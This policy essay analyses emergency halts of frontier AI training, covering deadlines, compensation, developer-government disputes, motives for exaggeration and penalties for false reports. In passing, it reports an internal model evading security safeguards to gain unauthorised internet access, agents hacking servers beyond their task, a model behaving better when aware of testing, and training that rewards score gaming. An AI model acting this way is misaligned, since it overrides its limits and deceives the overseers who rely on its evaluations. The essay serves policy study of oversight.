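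Their fines might be too low. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum of $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. That equals the daily cost of the pause in the illustrative example, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is half as much. A developer could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to pause, unless the threat of prison under the FRONTIER Act deterred its managers.

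A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and promised due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but they were still working on the text. That week, California published recommendations for a state power to order immediate shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the summaries of both proposals do not specify what evidence would count as an emergency. By November 23, neither proposal had become law, and an updated version of the FRONTIER Act had not either.

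### Expiry dates and the burden of proof

An interim halt should expire unless the government keeps supporting it with better evidence. Otherwise a provisional finding could stop a company for months without anyone having to defend it. One possible schedule is:

| Deadline | What the government needs to keep training stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A valid positive result and a short explanation, approved by a senior official |
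| Day 3 | The full notice, with settings and transcripts |
| Day 14 | A referee's re-test that supports the finding |
| Day 30 | A panel's decision that the results meet the threshold |

If the government misses a deadline, training could resume under limits. This gives the government a reason to hurry without lifting all restrictions on a dangerous model because of a paperwork failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse if the secretary missed the deadline, while a clinical hold continues even if the FDA is late. Resuming under limits is a compromise between these two rules. The deadlines should move later if the developer causes the delay, and the limits should end as soon as the referee or the panel clears the model.

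This schedule raises the burden of proof by demanding stronger evidence and more independent judges, without raising the required probability. Making the government eventually show that a crossing was more likely than not, as lawyers might expect, makes sense only if *C* and *L* are equal, because a 50% cut-off treats a needless pause as just as bad as a missed crossing. In the example, that cut-off would let training continue at a *p* of 27%, at an expected cost of $5.4 billion. A panel could instead use the published cut-off and require reliable, reproduced evidence for its estimate of *p*.

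A long dispute may justify raising the cut-off. If *C* and *L* both grow in proportion to the length of the dispute, their ratio stays the same and so does the cut-off. But the cost of a pause may grow faster, because a developer can recover from losing a week more easily than from losing three months. Harm from continuing can also accelerate as the model becomes more capable, so a dispute's length alone doesn't show that a halt should end.

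### Who pays for a mistaken halt

If the referee or the panel finds that the model never crossed the threshold, the developer has borne the cost of a halt meant to protect everyone else. Compensating it for at least part of that cost would be fair and would give it less reason to fight the halt. In private lawsuits in American courts, a party that wants a preliminary injunction normally has to provide security for the other side's losses in case the order proves mistaken. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, so a developer would probably need a specific law to recover anything, and the official summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention compensation.

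The money should not come from the tester's own budget. In the example, the tester would expect to pay about $0.44 billion per pause and would receive nothing for the catastrophes it prevented, so it might hesitate to report that a model had crossed the threshold. A levy on frontier developers could pay for a separate fund, which would work like insurance against false alarms.

The fund could cover measurable costs, such as idle computers and staff, but not the value of a lost lead over competitors, which a company could easily exaggerate. It should pay slightly less than the full cost, because otherwise a developer whose training run was going badly might welcome or even provoke a false alarm. A developer that withheld evidence or caused the delay should receive nothing.

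## When the developer reports a crossing and the government disagrees

Sometimes a developer reports that its model has crossed a capability threshold, but the government tester finds that it has not. This disagreement hardly matters for the developer's own training run. No law appears to require a company to keep training a model it considers too dangerous, so the developer can stop regardless of the government's finding.

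But the developer can't stop its rivals from building an equally dangerous model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon have one. The companies know this. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says in its framework that the framework's benefit to society depends on other organisations providing similar protection.

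The disagreement therefore matters most when one developer's finding would trigger a halt for others. It also matters when the government wants the model built or released. Officials can pressure a company without ordering it to do anything. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military uses of its models. A government finding of "not crossed" would give officials an argument for putting similar pressure on a developer that had stopped a training run.

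### What developers did on their own findings

OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28 it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

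In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Anthropic did not say that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and it did not need the government's agreement.

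Two decisions from April 2026 come closer to a threshold finding. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, although its framework had no cyber threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity and released it with extra safeguards. OpenAI would have stopped training only if it had rated the model "Critical". A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

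Government tests broadly supported both companies. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and later in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. A model qualifies for OpenAI's "High" label if it can automate either attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A sceptical official could have questioned whether GPT-5.5 met the first criterion, because AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, but would have had to dispute both to reject the label.

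No government tester or official appears to have publicly argued that either company overstated the danger. American officials took Anthropic's description of Mythos very seriously. They approved a list of organisations that could use an early version, and in June David Sacks called the technology a cyberweapon while defending the export controls on its successors. By then the government was more alarmed than Anthropic and was using the company's own warnings against it.

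### Amodei and Trump in September

The clearest public disagreement between an alarmed developer and a relaxed government was about policy, not one model's test results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

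Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he was not asking for a halt. Anthropic would start by giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law made this difficult, and the United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

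President Trump rejected restrictions on AI on September 29. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, as Rugaber and colleagues report. He argued mainly that the United States was leading China in a race that would have no second place. The two countries had agreed a week earlier on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw little reason to cooperate further.

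Later that day, both men signed the voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. Neither had to change his position, because the accord did not limit the pace of development or rule out later laws.

More testing would not have settled this argument, because Amodei was predicting what future models might do and Trump was talking about competition. A capability threshold would have given them a narrower question to disagree about, though a president who opposed any slowdown might also have opposed adopting a threshold.

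### Why a developer might exaggerate

Some academics think the companies' warnings are overblown. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American, which also reports that sceptics see the warnings as a business strategy. A tester who receives an alarming report has at least four possible motives to consider:

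| Motive | Evidence that points towards it | Evidence that points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The company gives up sales or time, and others can reproduce its results | It carries on at full speed |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims come with little data, just before a product launch or share sale | The company gives testers the model and all its results |
| Slowing competitors | The company wants rules that would mostly affect others | It accepts the same rules first, or wants rules that cover more of its own models |
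| Shifting liability | It wants legal protection in return for reporting | It accepts full responsibility for harm |

Developers mostly answer the charge of exaggeration by pointing to how their caution hurts them. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had studied risks and argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit oneself). In his November essay he added that the company had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki made a similar point when he published the company's pretraining losses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

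The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals are only months behind. But its shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, but investors didn't punish the company for its caution.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, so it counts against the charge of hype. It also shows that Anthropic itself had not slowed down much by October.

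There is some evidence against the two remaining motives. Since June, Anthropic has wanted to lower the computing threshold in rules for large developers from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models it released this year fall below 10^26, so the change could bring more of them under the rules, though it would also affect smaller competitors. On liability, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's statement that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A warning might still help a company in court, because the company could argue that the government knew of the danger and did nothing.

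A developer may report a crossing partly or wholly out of self-interest and still be right. Testers should therefore consider the developer's motives when deciding how carefully to check the report, but judge whether it is correct by the model's performance.

### How suspicion weakens a warning

A small calculation shows how much trust matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model has crossed the threshold. An honest developer reports 60% of real crossings and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that haven't crossed. A dishonest developer reports a crossing whatever its tests show. If *s* is the chance that the developer is dishonest, its report multiplies the odds of a crossing by

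(0.6(1 − *s*) + *s*) / (0.05(1 − *s*) + *s*)

The last column covers the case where a government test then finds no crossing. The test detects 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that have not crossed the threshold. Its errors are independent of the developer's.

| Chance that the developer is dishonest | Report multiplies the odds by | Chance of a crossing after the report | Chance after the government disagrees |
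|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 57% | 23% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 33% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 19% | 5% |

The developer knows whether it is honest. If it is, it should still see a 23% chance that its model is dangerous after the government's negative result, and it has good reason to keep training stopped. A government that thinks there is a 30% chance the developer is dishonest would see only a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The two can therefore disagree even after exchanging every test result, because the government can't be sure the developer is honest. Giving the government the model and the raw transcripts helps, because it can then check the evidence without trusting the developer.

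Checking a developer's report is difficult when the evidence is commercially valuable. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason, but a company that wanted to exaggerate could give the same one. A government tester therefore needs to see the unredacted evidence in confidence before a report affects anyone else.

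### What Anthropic proposed in December

On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. He published Anthropic's loss figures and supported shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses what models learn in later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 compared with about 0.902), which would normally suggest greater ability. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

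Second, a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it finishes pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To make an index score look worse, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Third, a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed training task can reward a model for gaming its score. Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models somewhat support this. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit.

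Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- the model's general ability after all its training, using an index such as Epoch's;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how closely people remain involved.

He wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies and check these figures, with access to powerful unreleased models. According to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to such evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company plans to use several organisations, which would also report incidents and verify safety practices.

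Outside measurement is especially important when one company's finding could affect another, because a company may test its rivals' models differently from its own. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with publicly available ones, so the figures may understate what OpenAI's models can do. A developer that wanted to stop its rivals might do the opposite and work unusually hard to bring out their models' dangerous abilities.

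Kaplan worried about companies gaming tests to look weaker than they are. A company that wanted to look more dangerous could also game them by training on questions similar to the benchmarks, and its customers would probably welcome the higher score. A report that affects rivals should therefore rely on tasks the developer has never seen.

The proposal fits with a waiting period that Amodei announced in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. A government tester could use those two weeks to check a reported crossing before the model contributes to its successor.

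### Whose models should the report affect?

If one developer's report were enough to stop every developer, any company could halt its competitors by claiming to have a dangerous model. Even honest companies would cause many needless halts, because each false alarm would stop the whole industry. But if a report never affected other developers, the most honest developer would stop while its rivals carried on.

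A better rule would require more evidence as the effects of a report widen:

| Effect of the report | What it takes | If the government tester disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own training stops | The developer's word | The developer can stay stopped |
| Testers examine rivals' most capable models | Evidence that the tester can check within three days | The tests still go ahead, unless the tester shows that the evidence is false or the test was broken |
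| A rival's training stops | A confirmed crossing by that rival's model, within 14 days | Training continues, but the reporting developer can take the dispute to a panel |

The last row matters because a finding about one company's model is only indirect evidence about another's. Two models with the same general score may differ greatly in their hacking or biology skills, so testers need to examine each one.

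The 14-day limit needs a rule for what happens if the tester does nothing. If the report lapsed, a government that opposed any slowdown could ignore it. If it took effect automatically, a developer could overwhelm the tester with reports and stop its rivals without proof. The case could instead pass to an independent panel with its own deadline and access to all the models.

The wording of a threshold could also cause a dispute. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models. Such expectations may be a good reason for a company to prepare, but one developer's forecast should not stop a rival's existing model. Any effects on other developers should depend on what a tester can observe.

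### Penalties and honest reporting

If reports took effect before anyone checked them, the penalty for knowingly false ones would have to be very large. Suppose a false report would stop a rival for two weeks and be worth $500 million to the company that filed it. If investigators can prove one lie in five, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.2) to make lying unprofitable on average.

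Requiring confirmation first would reduce the gain from lying. If only 10% of false reports got past the government's test, the expected gain would be $50 million, and a fine above $250 million would be enough to deter lying.

The smaller fine would also frighten honest developers less. In the earlier example, 43% of an honest developer's reports are false alarms. If investigators mistook 2% of those for lies, the larger fine would cost an honest developer an average of about $21 million per report, and the smaller one about $2 million. A company might stay silent if that would let it avoid this cost.

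The law should therefore punish deception, not error. Fabricated transcripts, or internal messages showing that managers knew the model lacked the ability, would be good evidence of a lie, but a failed re-test would not. Hiding a crossing should carry at least as large a penalty as inventing one, because otherwise developers would always be safer staying silent.

The risk of new restrictions may deter honest reporting more than fines do. Anthropic warned the public about Mythos, and two months later officials cited the danger it had described when they restricted its newer models. Other developers may have concluded that it is better to say less. The government could partly remedy this by promising not to punish a company solely on the basis of its own prompt, honest report. American pilots have a similar protection. If they report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system within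 ten days, they can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

The protection should still let the government restrict a dangerous model, since that is the purpose of the report. A developer would therefore still risk losing time and sales by reporting a crossing. Testing its closest rivals at the same time would make this risk easier to accept, because a rival with an equally dangerous model would have to stop too.
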